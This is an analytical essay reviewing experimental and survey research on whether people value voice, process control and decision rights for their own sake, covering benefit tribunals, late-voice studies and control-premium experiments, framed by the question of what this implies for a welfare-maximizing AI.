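# Do people value voice and control for their own sake? The evidence, and what it implies for a welfare-maximizing AI

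## What it means to value a procedure apart from its outcome

People often care about how a decision is made as well as what is decided. Psychologists, legal scholars and economists have studied this since the 1970s, mainly in courts, workplaces and elections. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the psychological and legal research, reported that citizens care greatly about how authorities reach a decision. It is less clear whether people value having a say for its own sake or only for the results they expect it to bring. The answer matters to anyone who designs a court or a firm. It would also matter to a welfare-maximizing AI, one that chooses whatever it estimates will produce the greatest total human welfare, because it would have to determine whether people lose anything when it decides for them as well as they would have themselves.

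Suppose two tribunals hear appeals over welfare benefits, and any given claimant would get the same decision from either. One lets claimants speak to the panel, while the other decides from written documents alone. Are claimants better off at the tribunal that lets them speak, and what evidence would show it?

British benefit tribunals hold both oral hearings, at which the claimant or a representative may speak, and paper hearings, at which the panel looks only at written evidence (Neath Port Talbot Council, *What happens at the tribunal*). In the twelve months to September 1997, social security tribunals found for the appellant in about 55% of some 66,000 attended appeals and about 12% of some 55,000 unattended ones (Hansard, 1998). Speaking may account for only part of that gap, because most tribunals let users choose the form of hearing and each case has its own facts (Nuffield Foundation,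 2019). People with strong cases may be more likely to attend.

Either way, a real claimant has a good reason to want an oral hearing even if they don't value it for itself. That is why we assume that the two imaginary tribunals would reach the same decision for each claimant. Equal success rates would not be enough, because one tribunal might rule for the people with sound claims and the other for the same number of people picked almost at random.

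### The terms

The claimant at the oral tribunal has voice, which is the chance to state her views to the decision-maker, whether or not they influence the decision. Process control goes further than voice. It is control over what evidence and argument the decision-maker hears, for instance through the choice of witnesses. Decision control is control over the decision itself. Litigants in some court-ordered arbitration have a share of it, since they can reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial. A decision right is the recognized authority to make a given choice. It usually brings decision control with it, though a judge who signs whatever the clerk drafts still holds the right after leaving control to the clerk.

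Researchers use "procedural justice" to mean the fairness that people perceive in how an authority makes a decision and treats them while making it. "Procedural utility" is the economists' term for well-being that comes from a procedure rather than its result. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) traced this well-being to three psychological needs: autonomy, competence, and relatedness, which includes the need for respect as a member of a group. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2004) also included the pleasure of an activity such as gambling in procedural utility.

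The instrumental value of a procedure comes from the outcomes people expect it to produce. Any value that remains when those expected outcomes are held fixed is non-instrumental. Some of it may be relational, which means it comes from being shown respect and having standing in a group. Cropanzano (2001) reviewed research on fairness at work and set out instrumental, relational and moral explanations for why people care about fairness. The moral explanation makes welfare harder to measure, since a person may insist on a fair procedure simply because she thinks it is right, even if it makes her no better off.

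### The working equation

A simple equation separates the two kinds of value:

V(p) = E[u(x) | p] + v(p)

Here V(p) is the total value of procedure p to a person, x is the outcome, and u(x) is the value she places on that outcome. Her expected outcome value, E[u(x) | p], is the average of u(x) weighted by each outcome's probability under p. The last term, v(p), is the non-instrumental value.

If two procedures lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, their expected outcome values are equal, so any difference in how much a person values them is a difference in v. If we set v to zero for the paper hearing, then v for the oral hearing is the most a claimant would pay to have it instead. It is negative for a claimant who dreads addressing a panel and would have to be paid to do it.

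A hypothetical example shows how easily v can be mismeasured. Suppose the benefit at stake is £1,000, both tribunals grant half of all appeals, and the claimant values a chance of winning at its average payoff. She offers £30 for the oral hearing. If she believes her chances are the same at either tribunal, v is £30. If she believes that speaking raises her chance from 50% to 53%, the extra three points are worth £30 to her, and v is zero. Such a belief would be plausible given the gap of more than 40 points in the British figures, and a researcher who didn't ask about it would wrongly attribute the whole £30 to the value she places on being heard.

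The equation also relies on assumptions that may be false. It adds the two kinds of value as if they were independent, but Frey and colleagues argue that a bad result is easier to accept after a good procedure, and that a good result may give little satisfaction after a bad one. The size of v may also vary with the stakes. In the experiment reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) put a price on keeping a decision for oneself and found that it was higher when the stakes were larger. Payments also measure value in pounds rather than welfare. Paying £30 is a greater sacrifice for a claimant with no savings than for a rich one, so adding up payments across people gives more weight to the wishes of the rich.

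Some economists would object that v(p) is just another outcome. Frey and colleagues agree that it is if "outcome" covers everything a person values. They reply that economists in practice mean something narrower, often just money, and that this narrower meaning leaves out a source of well-being worth studying. That seems right as far as it goes, but a more serious objection is that if v(p) covers whatever the outcomes fail to explain, it can explain any behaviour at all. Frey and Stutzer acknowledge this danger of tautology and answer that researchers must specify in advance when procedures will affect behaviour or well-being. Researchers must also rule out other explanations for what the outcomes leave unexplained.

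### What else could explain the preference

People may value a procedure only because they expect it to bring better outcomes, and the tribunal figures show how large the improvement can be. Outcomes here include more than the verdict, since a claimant who attends may learn why she lost and so make a better claim next year.

A false belief in one's influence is harder to remove than real influence. The researcher can equalize the real chances while the claimant still believes that her story will sway the panel. The amount she pays then reflects the outcome she expects, and it would shrink if she learned the truth. Telling participants the odds helps only if they believe what they are told.

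Dislike of risk can also look like a desire for control. In *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2014), one player bid for the right to make a choice that set both players' payoffs. If the bid failed, the other player chose. A higher bid made the bidder more likely to hold the right but also made the bidder's payoff less uncertain, so a cautious player with no interest in control would bid high too. The experimenters therefore measured each player's attitude to risk in a separate game and compared the actual bids with those that this attitude alone would produce. Dislike of ambiguity raises a related problem, since people may avoid a decision-maker because they do not know the odds rather than because they object to someone else deciding.

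Then there is fear of regret. A claimant may want to speak so that, if she loses, she will not lie awake wondering whether she could have saved the case. This looks procedural, yet the feared regret comes from a bad result joined to the thought that speaking might have prevented it. Where speaking could not have changed anything, the regret rests on a mistake. (Regret can push the other way too: some people hand a choice over so as not to be the one who chose badly.)

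It is less clear that a signal of respect belongs on this list. When a panel listens to a claimant, it may show her that officials regard her as someone whose account matters. One could call that an outcome, since a courteous letter might have given her the same good news about her standing. If officials treat respected people better the next time, that part of the value is instrumental. But listening to someone is also a way of respecting her, not just evidence of respect. Frey and colleagues hold that voice matters both because it gives people a sense of autonomy and competence and because it tells them about their place in the group. With the decision and its later consequences held fixed, the value of respect is part of v(p) by definition, but it still makes sense to measure it separately. An authority that takes a decision away from people could still provide much of the benefit by treating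 them well if respect accounts for most of v, but not if control does.

Even with a clean estimate of v, we know little about people's motives. Neri and Rommeswinkel distinguished three reasons to value a decision right, namely freedom, power and protection from interference. A person has freedom when her preferences determine her own outcome, and power when they determine someone else's. She suffers interference when someone else's preferences determine hers. Depending on the treatment and the statistical model, dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, and there was only weak evidence of a taste for freedom or power. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira, 2024) tested a different set of motives in France and Japan, including power and independence from others, and found that only self-reliance was significant. Independence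 from others sounds close to freedom from interference, so the two results seem to conflict. None of these motives fits the claimant at the oral tribunal very well. Her words don't change the outcome, so on Neri and Rommeswinkel's definitions she gains no freedom or power and escapes no interference. If she still values speaking, it must be for another reason, such as respect or the relief of telling her story.

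### Four kinds of measure

Researchers have looked for v(p) in fairness ratings, paid choices, reports of life satisfaction, and behaviour such as voting or obeying the law.

Fairness ratings are easy to collect and can rank many procedures at once. Frey and colleagues describe surveys about a shortage in which a seller raises the price. In one, 73% of respondents thought the price rise unfair, 57% thought it unfair for local authorities to allocate the goods, and 24% thought first come, first served unfair. Only 14% considered a random draw fair. The ranking is clear, but it doesn't measure welfare. Someone with nothing at stake can rate a procedure's fairness, and the rating doesn't show how much anyone would give up to have a fairer one. The ratings may not even concern procedure. In an earlier survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 82% of respondents called it unfair to raise the price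 of snow shovels after a snowstorm, which the researchers attributed to a belief that buyers are entitled to the usual terms.

Paid choices come closest to the definition of v, because the experimenter fixes the outcomes and the participant gives up real money. Neri and Rommeswinkel put the average value of the decision right at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. Experiments of this kind supply most estimates of the control premium, the payoff people forgo to keep control of a decision. But a payment shows only what someone wants at the moment of choice. She may overestimate how much she will enjoy deciding, or pay out of principle. Laboratory auctions measure what psychologists call "decision utility", the utility that choices imply, but not "experienced utility", the pleasure or pain that follows.

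Reports of life satisfaction are meant to measure well-being directly. Surveys usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, often on a ten-point scale. In defence of the measure, Frey and Stutzer cite evidence that people who report high well-being smile more in company, that their spouses and friends also rate them as happy, and that they are less likely to kill themselves. So the answers reflect something real, though this evidence does not establish that a seven means the same to everyone. The larger difficulty is that researchers cannot hold outcomes fixed outside the laboratory. They have to find people who share the results of a procedure but not the procedure itself, as Frey and Stutzer tried to do by comparing Swiss citizens with resident foreigners, who live under the same policies but cannot vote. The scale is also coarse, so it may register the effect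 of a lasting condition such as the right to vote, but probably not the effect of one afternoon before a tribunal.

Behaviour is useful evidence because it shows choices people actually make, sometimes at a sacrifice. People vote although a single vote almost never changes a result, which suggests that they get something from voting besides the result. But duty would explain this as well as enjoyment does. Acceptance of decisions raises a similar doubt. Frey and colleagues give most prominence to a 1993 study by Lind and others of litigants in court-ordered arbitration. Litigants who judged the arbitration fair were much more likely to accept the award, and perceived fairness predicted acceptance better than the size of the award did. Frey and colleagues conclude that fair treatment affected the litigants' well-being. But a litigant who thinks the arbitrator weighed the evidence properly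 also has reason to expect the same result at trial, and may accept the award to save the expense. Obedience is even weaker evidence. Frey and colleagues report from Switzerland that taxpayers may pay more readily when officials treat them with respect, but that is useful to the treasury whether or not it benefits the taxpayers.

The most direct test of the two tribunals would therefore use more than one of these measures. Researchers would randomly assign claimants to speak or stay silent, make sure they believed their odds were the same either way, ask what they would pay to switch, and check later how they were doing. Guaranteeing equal odds is difficult. If the panel ignores what claimants say, the decisions will match, but claimants who know this may feel insulted by the hearing, and those who don't may value it for an influence they do not have.

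## Testing whether a hearing matters when it cannot change the decision

A researcher can stop speech from influencing a decision by letting people speak only after the decision is made. Suppose a tribunal tells a claimant that her appeal has failed, and then invites her to give her side. If she understands that the decision is final and still thinks the tribunal fairer for having heard her, she can hardly value the hearing as a way to win that appeal. Lind, Kanfer and Earley used this idea in a 1990 experiment to test two explanations of why people like to be heard, one based on control and the other on respect.

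### The control model

The control explanation came from the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. Their book *Procedural Justice* (1975) reports laboratory experiments on adversary trials, in which each side's lawyer finds and presents the evidence, and inquisitorial trials, in which the judge or an investigator working for the court controls it.

Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of the book describes an experiment in which participants faced a hypothetical charge of business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and left the rest unsure. They then tried each person under one of the two systems and announced a verdict. Both the people on trial and the observers favoured the adversary system. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it to three alternatives, although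 French and German courts do not use it.

Another experiment separately tested three features that distinguish an adversary trial from an inquisitorial one: there are two lawyers instead of one, the lawyer is on the client's side, and the client chooses the lawyer. Each feature raised the satisfaction of the people on trial by the same amount. Observers, who had no stake in the case, cared only that there were two lawyers. So having a stake made people want an ally of their own, beyond seeing both sides represented.

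Thibaut and Walker concluded that people had these preferences because of how control was distributed. People whose interests conflict will let a third party control the decision, since they may never agree, but they want to keep process control. Their 1978 paper, *A Theory of Procedure*, explains this by arguing that a just division of what is in dispute depends on what each side has put into the relationship, and that each side knows its own contribution best. On this account, process control is valuable because it leads to fairer outcomes.

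Some of the evidence fits the view that people want control in order to win. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, in *Procedure* (1976), summarized an earlier experiment in which some participants knew that the evidence favoured them and others knew it was against them. Both groups ranked the adversary procedure first. But those with the stronger evidence were more willing to let a third party control the evidence and the decision, while those with the weaker evidence wanted as little third-party control as possible. This would make sense if people want control in order to win, since someone with a weak case has more to gain from shaping what the judge hears. Participants who didn't yet know which side the evidence favoured preferred procedures they thought would help the weaker side but still give both sides a chance to present their case.

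People may also want less control when the dispute is mainly about facts. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, reported three experiments on how the public sees different kinds of case. People thought that a "whodunit" murder trial was much more about truth than justice. They associated inquisitorial procedures with accuracy, and were more willing to accept a tribunal and its decision when the procedure suited the dispute. These results count against Thibaut and Walker's recommendation of adversary trials for all legal cases, but they are compatible with the idea that people judge a procedure by what it is good for.

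One result fits the control model less well. Thibaut and Walker expected participants to feel less in control when the judge took an active part in an adversary trial, but the judge's activity made no difference to how just they thought the trial was.

Diamond and Zeisel had broader doubts, because almost all the participants were students and the inquisitorial trials were close to caricature. In real European courts, lawyers oppose each other, suggest evidence and ask their own questions once the judge has finished. The experiments also left open why people wanted process control. An adversary trial gives a defendant an advocate, a chance to be heard and perhaps a better chance of winning, and her satisfaction with the trial doesn't show which of these she values.

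### The group-value and relational models

In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Lind and Tyler proposed the explanation based on respect. In their group-value model, people care about their standing in the groups they belong to and learn about it from how authorities treat them. A claimant can therefore value a hearing as a sign of her standing even if she loses.

Tyler and Lind developed the idea into the relational model in *A Relational Model of Authority in Groups* (1992). In this model, people judge an authority on its neutrality (whether it decides without bias and on the facts), its trustworthiness (whether it means well and tries to be fair) and the standing it gives them (whether it treats them with the respect due to members of the group). A claimant might doubt that an AI judge could give her standing, even if she thought it was neutral.

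The models predict different reactions to a hearing held after the decision. If people want to speak only because speaking improves their outcomes, they should think such a hearing is no fairer than having no hearing, but they should think it is fairer if they also want respect.

The comparison between early and late hearings is less useful because both models could predict the same result. The control model implies that people will like a late hearing less because it can't influence the decision. The group-value model could imply the same, because asking for someone's opinion when it is too late to use it is a weaker sign of respect. Only comparing a late hearing with no hearing at all tests whether people value a hearing solely for its influence on the decision.

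### The experiment with late voice

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, made both comparisons. They asked 179 male students to produce schedules and set them a work goal of 10. Some students gave their opinion of the goal before the experimenter set it, some gave it afterwards, and some never had the chance. Within each of these groups, the experimenters gave some students relevant information about the task, some irrelevant information and some none.

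Students who had no voice gave the procedure an average fairness rating of 2.43, compared with 3.15 for those who spoke after the decision and 3.70 for those who spoke before it. Speaking beforehand therefore raised the rating by 1.27, and speaking afterward, when it could no longer change the decision, raised it by 0.72, or about 57% as much.

The researchers then tested how much of the effect came from a feeling of control. Their mediation test compared how well voice predicted fairness ratings before and after they removed whatever the students' reports of control could predict. Voice explained 19% of the variation in the ratings before this step and 3% after it. The large drop supports the control model, because it suggests that voice seemed fair mostly when it gave people a sense of control. The remaining 3% gives some support to the group-value model.

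Variance depends on the square of the differences between groups, so a fall from 19% to 3% means that those differences shrank to roughly two-fifths of their original size, not to a sixth. This is not so far from the 57% for late voice.

Neither figure isolates non-instrumental value, however. Students who spoke after the decision still reported some control, even though the experimenter had told them that they had no influence. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, noted that people in such experiments often think a late hearing may affect the outcome. If these students did too, part of the 0.72 came from a mistaken hope of changing the decision.

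The mediation test could understate or overstate the non-instrumental value of a hearing. It could understate it because people may enjoy feeling in control for its own sake, and adjusting for control removes that value too. Students who felt well treated might also have reported more control for that reason, in which case the adjustment removed some of the effect of respect. The test could overstate the value because a few questions measure control imperfectly, so some of the effect of control remains after the adjustment.

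In the early hearing, the experimenter first proposed a goal of 12 schedules and lowered it to 10 after the student spoke, so these students had apparently won something by speaking. The gap of 0.55 between early and late voice therefore combines the value of speaking in time to affect the decision with the pleasure of getting one's way. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between late voice and silence, which is good evidence that a hearing can seem fairer than none even when it comes too late. It is much less certain how much of that improvement has nothing to do with influence.

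### Measuring people's hopes directly

Thibaut and Walker's argument was about outcomes, but researchers often tested it by asking people how much control they felt. Hildreth and colleagues instead asked people how likely they thought they were to win. They gave 129 students five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box and promised $5 to the half whose lists a judge found more creative. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenter told the others that participants normally did this, but that this group would write about their home towns.

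Only half the students could win, so giving everyone a voice could not improve everyone's chances. Yet students who argued their case rated their chances about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average) higher than those who did not. They also rated the procedure fairer, at 6.88 versus 6.48 on an eight-point scale.

The students' higher hopes of winning did not explain their higher fairness ratings, contrary to what the control model predicts. Students who expected to win were barely more likely to think the procedure fair (the correlation was .035), and a mediation test found no significant effect of voice on fairness through expectations. The students gave these ratings before they learned the result, so winning or losing could not have affected them.

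In a second experiment, with 355 participants, Hildreth and colleagues added a group who wrote about their home towns and were never told that anyone could argue their case. Fairness ratings averaged 6.58 among people with a voice, 6.28 in the new group and 6.09 among people whom the experimenter openly denied a voice. Participants' reports of how respected and valued they felt helped to explain why people with a voice gave higher ratings than people openly denied one. Neither respect nor expectations significantly explained the difference between people with a voice and the new group.

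Part of the apparent value of voice may therefore come from avoiding the insult of being refused it. If so, a claimant at either of the two tribunals who knows that others get to speak would lose more from a paper hearing than one who never considered speaking. However, the difference in fairness ratings between the two groups that did not speak was too small to rule out chance.

The evidence about respect is also weaker than it seems. The researchers measured respect with statements such as "The experimenter cares about my well-being", and fairness with questions such as how fairly participants had been treated in the session. The two measures correlated at .674. Both may simply reflect a good impression of the experimenter, in which case finding that one explains the other isn't very informative. The effects of voice were also small, explaining about 3% of the variance in fairness ratings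 in each experiment, far less than the 19% that Lind, Kanfer and Earley found before they adjusted for control.

Another reason for caution in using these results to estimate v, the non-instrumental value of a procedure, is that fairness ratings and payments may respond to different things. A claimant might pay for an oral hearing because it raises her hopes of winning, yet call it fair because the panel was polite. Hope did not explain the fairness ratings in these experiments, but it could still have inflated what people would pay.

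### Does voice matter more when it is useless?

In *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice*, Geddes, Merriman and colleagues (2003) randomly promised people different amounts of influence over the evaluation of a written assignment. People who appreciated the chance to appraise themselves gave higher ratings of justice, but beliefs about how much impact their self-appraisal had did not predict those ratings. This is weak support for the non-instrumental view, because saying that you appreciate a procedure is already close to approving of it.

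Appreciation mattered somewhat less to the undergraduates' ratings when they had more opportunity to influence the evaluation. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (Barry and Shapiro, 2000) similarly found, in two laboratory studies of people with grievances, that non-instrumental motives for speaking mattered more when people had little instrumental reason to speak.

If this is right, adding the two kinds of value together is a mistake. People may think mainly about winning when they have a real chance to change a decision, and notice the respect they are shown only when they have no such chance. An experiment with a hearing that cannot change the decision would then overstate the non-instrumental value of one that can. But neither study shows how much people would give up for either kind of value, so we don't know how large the error is.

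Late voice is harder to interpret outside the laboratory. Folger and Konovsky (1989), in *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, surveyed 217 employees of an American manufacturing plant. They asked what employees had been able to do after their last pay decision, such as find out the reasons, appeal or tell the supervisor how they felt. Employees who reported more of these opportunities trusted their supervisors more. But an appeal can change a pay rise, so employees may have valued these opportunities partly as a way to get more pay. Trust might also have come first, since employees who trust a supervisor may be more likely to believe they could have complained.

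### Voice as a clue to whether an authority is safe

Fairness heuristic theory offers another reason why people might want a hearing that can't help them. Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001) explained in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice* that someone who joins a group or accepts an authority may gain from cooperating, but she also risks exploitation and rejection. She needs to know whether she can trust those in charge and usually has no direct way to find out. So she relies on a heuristic, or mental shortcut, and assumes she can trust them if they treat her fairly.

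Two experimental findings by van den Bos and others, which Cropanzano and colleagues cited, fit the theory. People rely more on the procedure when they don't know what others received. They also give more weight to what they learn first, and their early judgment of fairness affects how they interpret later events.

First impressions may explain some of the gap between early and late voice. The students who spoke late in the 1990 experiment had already seen the experimenter set a goal without consulting them. If that impression lasted, speaking late would do less good than speaking early, even if speaking early had brought no concession.

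On this theory, a hearing's value is partly instrumental. A claimant takes the hearing as evidence that officials won't cheat her later, and it would be worth less to her if she had better evidence of their honesty. Claimants rarely know how a panel has treated similar cases, which is a reason to expect them to care a good deal about whether it listens. If they do, publishing reliable information about past decisions might give them some of the reassurance they now get from speaking.

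### When a hearing makes matters worse

Giving people a say can do harm by raising their hopes. In *Distributive and Procedural Justice*, the psychologist Robert Folger (1977) studied how voice and changes in people's rewards together affect their sense of unfair treatment. Psychologists call it a "frustration effect" when people who have had a say resent a bad outcome more than people who have had none. The effect is most plausible when people have reason to be suspicious, for example when they speak repeatedly without result or find that their peers also think the decision unfair.

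Voice raised hopes in the experiments by Hildreth and colleagues. In the second experiment, the researchers randomly told people that they had won or lost, then asked how they felt about the session and the experimenter. Losing made people more negative, but there was no reliable sign that voice affected winners and losers differently. So high hopes do not always lead to a backlash. But the session was short, the prize was only a chance to win a gift certificate, and nobody had much reason to suspect the judge.

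Ronald Cohen's *Procedural Justice and Participation* (1985) argued that workers have more reason to be suspicious of a hearing than the disputants in Thibaut and Walker's experiments did. The judge in those experiments was a third party with nothing to gain from the verdict, whereas an employer usually has a stake in the decision. The employer may ask for workers' opinions with no intention of listening, in order to make them accept a decision that suits the firm. Cohen warned that workers who see through this will resent it.

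His argument makes satisfaction weaker evidence of welfare. If a sham hearing works, workers say they are content while accepting worse terms than they might have won by resisting. A researcher who looked only at their fairness ratings would conclude that the hearing had made them better off.

The effect of hearing people only after a decision may depend on how confident the leader seems. In the two laboratory experiments of *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?*, people who spoke after a decision had more negative emotions and were more willing to withdraw than people who spoke before it, but only if the leader seemed confident. The researchers had predicted that people would value voice for its influence only under a confident leader. If this holds elsewhere, late hearings would upset claimants more when the panel seems confident.

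### Winners and losers

A hearing may also matter more to people who lose. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed 45 independent samples. In the most common pattern, the fairness of the procedure affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad, and the outcome affected them more when the procedure was unfair. People who got a bad outcome by an unfair procedure reacted worst. The pattern appeared in German, Dutch and Hong Kong samples as well as American ones, though cultures may differ in how much they value voice.

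In a 1993 study included in the review, Jerald Greenberg had 102 students do clerical work, paid some of them less than they had earned, and measured how much they stole. He varied how sound his method of setting their pay was and how considerately the experimenter treated them. Students stole the most when both their pay and their treatment were unfair. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) reported a similar pattern among people who had lost their jobs, people about to lose them and colleagues who had kept theirs. People reacted worse the more severe the consequences seemed, but only when they thought the procedure unfair.

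Brockner and Wiesenfeld discussed several possible reasons why fair procedures matter more to people when the outcome is bad. In Folger's referent cognitions theory, people resent a bad outcome when they can easily imagine a better one and think the procedure was unjustified. A fair procedure makes the better outcome harder to imagine. In the control model, people can put up with one defeat if they expect the procedure to bring better results in future. These explanations share the idea that bad news makes people look for reasons, and so pay attention to how the decision was made.

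The pattern is common, but the review doesn't show how strong it is. Its main table included only studies with a significant interaction on at least one major measure, and one study of employees whose supervisors had disciplined them found the interaction in just five of 18 tests. Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided against a meta-analysis, which would have pooled the results into an average effect, because the measures were too varied, ranging from theft to loyalty. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, a 1980 experiment, was one exception to the pattern. It put 111 male students on trial for wrongdoing they knew they hadn't committed. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, procedure and verdict each affected the main measures, but in general neither changed the effect of the other.

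If the value of a hearing does depend on the result, v should depend on the outcome x as well as on the procedure p:

V(p) = E[u(x) + v(p, x) | p]

Suppose a hearing that cannot affect the decision is worth £10 to a claimant who wins and £40 to one who loses. In a tribunal that grants half of all appeals, the average value is £25. In one that grants 12%, it is 0.12 × £10 + 0.88 × £40, or £36.40. Hearings would then do more good where more people lose. An experiment in which half the participants win would underestimate the value of a hearing in the second tribunal.

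But the pattern tends to reverse when people judge themselves instead of the authority. Brockner noted in *High procedural fairness* that a much smaller group of studies, on outcomes such as self-esteem, had found a different interaction. In one of them, Schroth and Shah asked 69 students about their self-esteem after a midterm exam. Self-esteem depended more on the exam result among students who thought the grading was fair. A student who does badly can blame the grading less easily if it was fair. Likewise, a claimant who loses after a full and fair hearing may trust the tribunal more but think less of herself. Her fairness rating would reflect the trust but not the loss of self-esteem.

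## Putting a price on the right to decide

Fairness ratings don't show what people would give up to have a say, so economists have run experiments in which people can pay to decide for themselves. These experiments measure what people will pay for decision rights, not for voice. The hard part is excluding the instrumental value of deciding.

### The delegation game

Bartling and colleagues put a price on the right to decide with a game in which a principal and an agent share a risky project. The principal starts with the decision right and may hand it to the agent. Whoever then holds it chooses one of two versions of the project, P or A, and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. That person alone pays for the effort. Version P is at least as good for the principal as version A, and version A is at least as good for the agent as version P.

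Both players state in advance which version they would choose and how much effort they would make. The principal also states the minimum effort she would accept from the agent. If the agent's effort reaches that minimum, the agent gets the right to decide. Otherwise, the principal keeps it. Neither sees the other's numbers beforehand.

The minimum works like a secret reserve price in an auction. If the principal sets it too low, she may hand the decision to an agent who leaves her worse off. If she sets it too high, she may keep a decision she would rather have handed over. Her best minimum is the effort level at which she doesn't mind who decides, whatever she expects the agent to do.

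In game 1, success pays the principal 220 points under version P and 190 under version A, and failure pays her 100 under either. An effort of e costs 0.01e² points. If she keeps the right and chooses version P, her average payoff is

100 + 1.2e − 0.01e²

If the principal keeps the decision, her average payoff is highest at an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points. She then has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, for an average of 136. If she hands the decision over, she pays nothing for effort, and an agent who chooses version A with effort m gives her an average of 100 + 0.9m, which equals 136 when m is 40. So a risk-neutral principal, who values a gamble at its average payoff, should demand an effort of 40 if she doesn't care about control.

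Suppose she demands an effort of 60 instead. She would then make 154 points on average by handing over the decision to an agent who worked that hard, and 136 by keeping it. Since she is only just willing to hand it over, she is acting as if deciding for herself were worth the 18-point difference, or about 13% of 136. If the agent chooses an effort of 50, she keeps the decision and makes 136 points on average when she could have had 145. A firm that employed her might call that a mistake, but she may think control is worth the nine points.

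### Valuing the same gambles without the decision

Most people are not risk-neutral, and in game 1 keeping control is the riskier option. A cautious principal who values money by its square root and has no interest in control would hand over the decision even if the agent's effort were only about 35. Judged by average payoffs, she would seem to give up 4.5 points to avoid the decision, but she only dislikes the risk.

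To deal with this, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's choices into two lotteries. The control lottery had the payoffs and probabilities she would have faced if she had decided for herself. The delegation lottery had those she would have faced if she had delegated to an agent who chose version A and made exactly the minimum effort. The experimenters didn't tell her where the lotteries came from, and neither lottery involved a right to decide.

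She then stated her certainty equivalent for each lottery, the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of it. The computer drew a sum at random. If the sum was at least as large as her figure, she received it. Otherwise, she played the lottery. Under this rule, she did best by stating her true figure.

In the game, the principal was indifferent between deciding for herself and delegating at her minimum. If she cared only about payoffs, the two lotteries should be worth the same to her. If she values the delegation lottery more, then something about holding the right must have made up the difference:

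control premium = CE(delegation lottery) − CE(control lottery)

Here CE stands for certainty equivalent. The risk-neutral principal who demanded 60 has a premium of 154 − 136 = 18 points. The cautious one values both lotteries at about 128 points, so her premium is correctly zero. Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have received, so generosity or envy affects both halves of the experiment equally and cancels out.

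The method assumes that the principal expects the agent to choose version A. If she thinks the agent might choose version P, she expects more from delegating than the delegation lottery offers, and her true premium is larger than the measured one.

The premium averaged 16.7% of the value of the control lottery. Neri and Rommeswinkel, describing the experiment, note that it was larger when the stakes were higher and when the two players' interests were more closely aligned. The effect of alignment is odd, because one might expect people to value the right to decide more when the other person wants something different.

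A rule of thumb could produce the same pattern. Suppose a risk-neutral principal demands as much effort from the agent as she would choose herself. This gives a premium of 13% in game 1 and 39% in game 5, where the two versions pay the same. Game 4 differs from game 1 only in having a sharper conflict of interest. There the rule gives no premium, because she would demand an effort of 60 even if she didn't care about control. The average over all ten games would be about 15%, close to the reported 16.7%.

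Bartling and colleagues argued that limits on people's reasoning do not explain the premium. The replication by Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) partly supports them. Individual principals had a premium reliably above zero in every game, including the four where the rule of thumb predicts none. The rule may still explain part of the premium.

The replication, run in Cologne with the original instructions and software, produced almost the same average premium, 17.0% among 60 individual principals. The researchers also had 30 pairs play as principals, with each pair chatting online until they agreed. The researchers had expected pairs to focus more on payoffs and less on control, but the pairs' average premium was 17.6%.

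The pairs behind this average differed widely. The premium was 8.6% in the 21 pairs where neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up, and 38.7% in the nine where at least one did. Discussion may help people see when they would gain by delegating, in which case part of the individual premium is a mistake. Consistent with this, members of the dissatisfied pairs more often confirmed a proposal before chatting about it. But the researchers called this analysis exploratory, nine pairs is very few, and they sorted the pairs by answers given after the experiment. A person who badly wants control may both demand a lot from the agent and be difficult to work with, which could also explain the difference.

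### Choosing between equally good options

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, avoided the subtraction. They looked for two options that a person liked equally, then asked what she would pay to choose between them herself. If she likes both equally, choosing can't get her a better result.

The options were lotteries, because researchers can adjust a lottery in small steps. Lottery A paid 1,600 points with a 75% chance and 600 otherwise. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal chances. Each participant chose between A and B ten times, and a computer set the larger prize each time to reveal as much as possible about her preferences. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent at a prize of 2,100. One participant took B whenever the prize was at least 2,200 and A whenever it was 2,180 or less, so the computer estimated that she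 would be indifferent at 2,190.

She then faced ten more decisions. In each, she could pay a stated price to pick the lottery herself or leave the choice to an anonymous participant, who earned the same fee whichever lottery they picked. Prices ranged from 600 points down to −600, where a negative price was a bonus for making the choice herself. The researchers left out a price of zero because it would have forced people who were indifferent about who chose to favour one option.

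The 1,422 participants, recruited online in 2021 and 2022, would pay an average of 67 points, or 5.2% of the lottery's expected utility, to choose for themselves. Of these participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% were neutral, and 27.1% would pay, or forgo a bonus, to have someone else choose.

The median was only 12 points, less than 1% of lottery A's average payoff of 1,350. Thirty people accepted every price offered, and five delegated regardless of the bonus. Without these 35 people the mean was still 57.9, so extreme answers don't fully explain the gap between mean and median. Most people cared little either way, but a sizeable minority cared a lot. Based on participants' average earnings, though, even the mean of 67 points was worth only about five pence, and the median about a penny.

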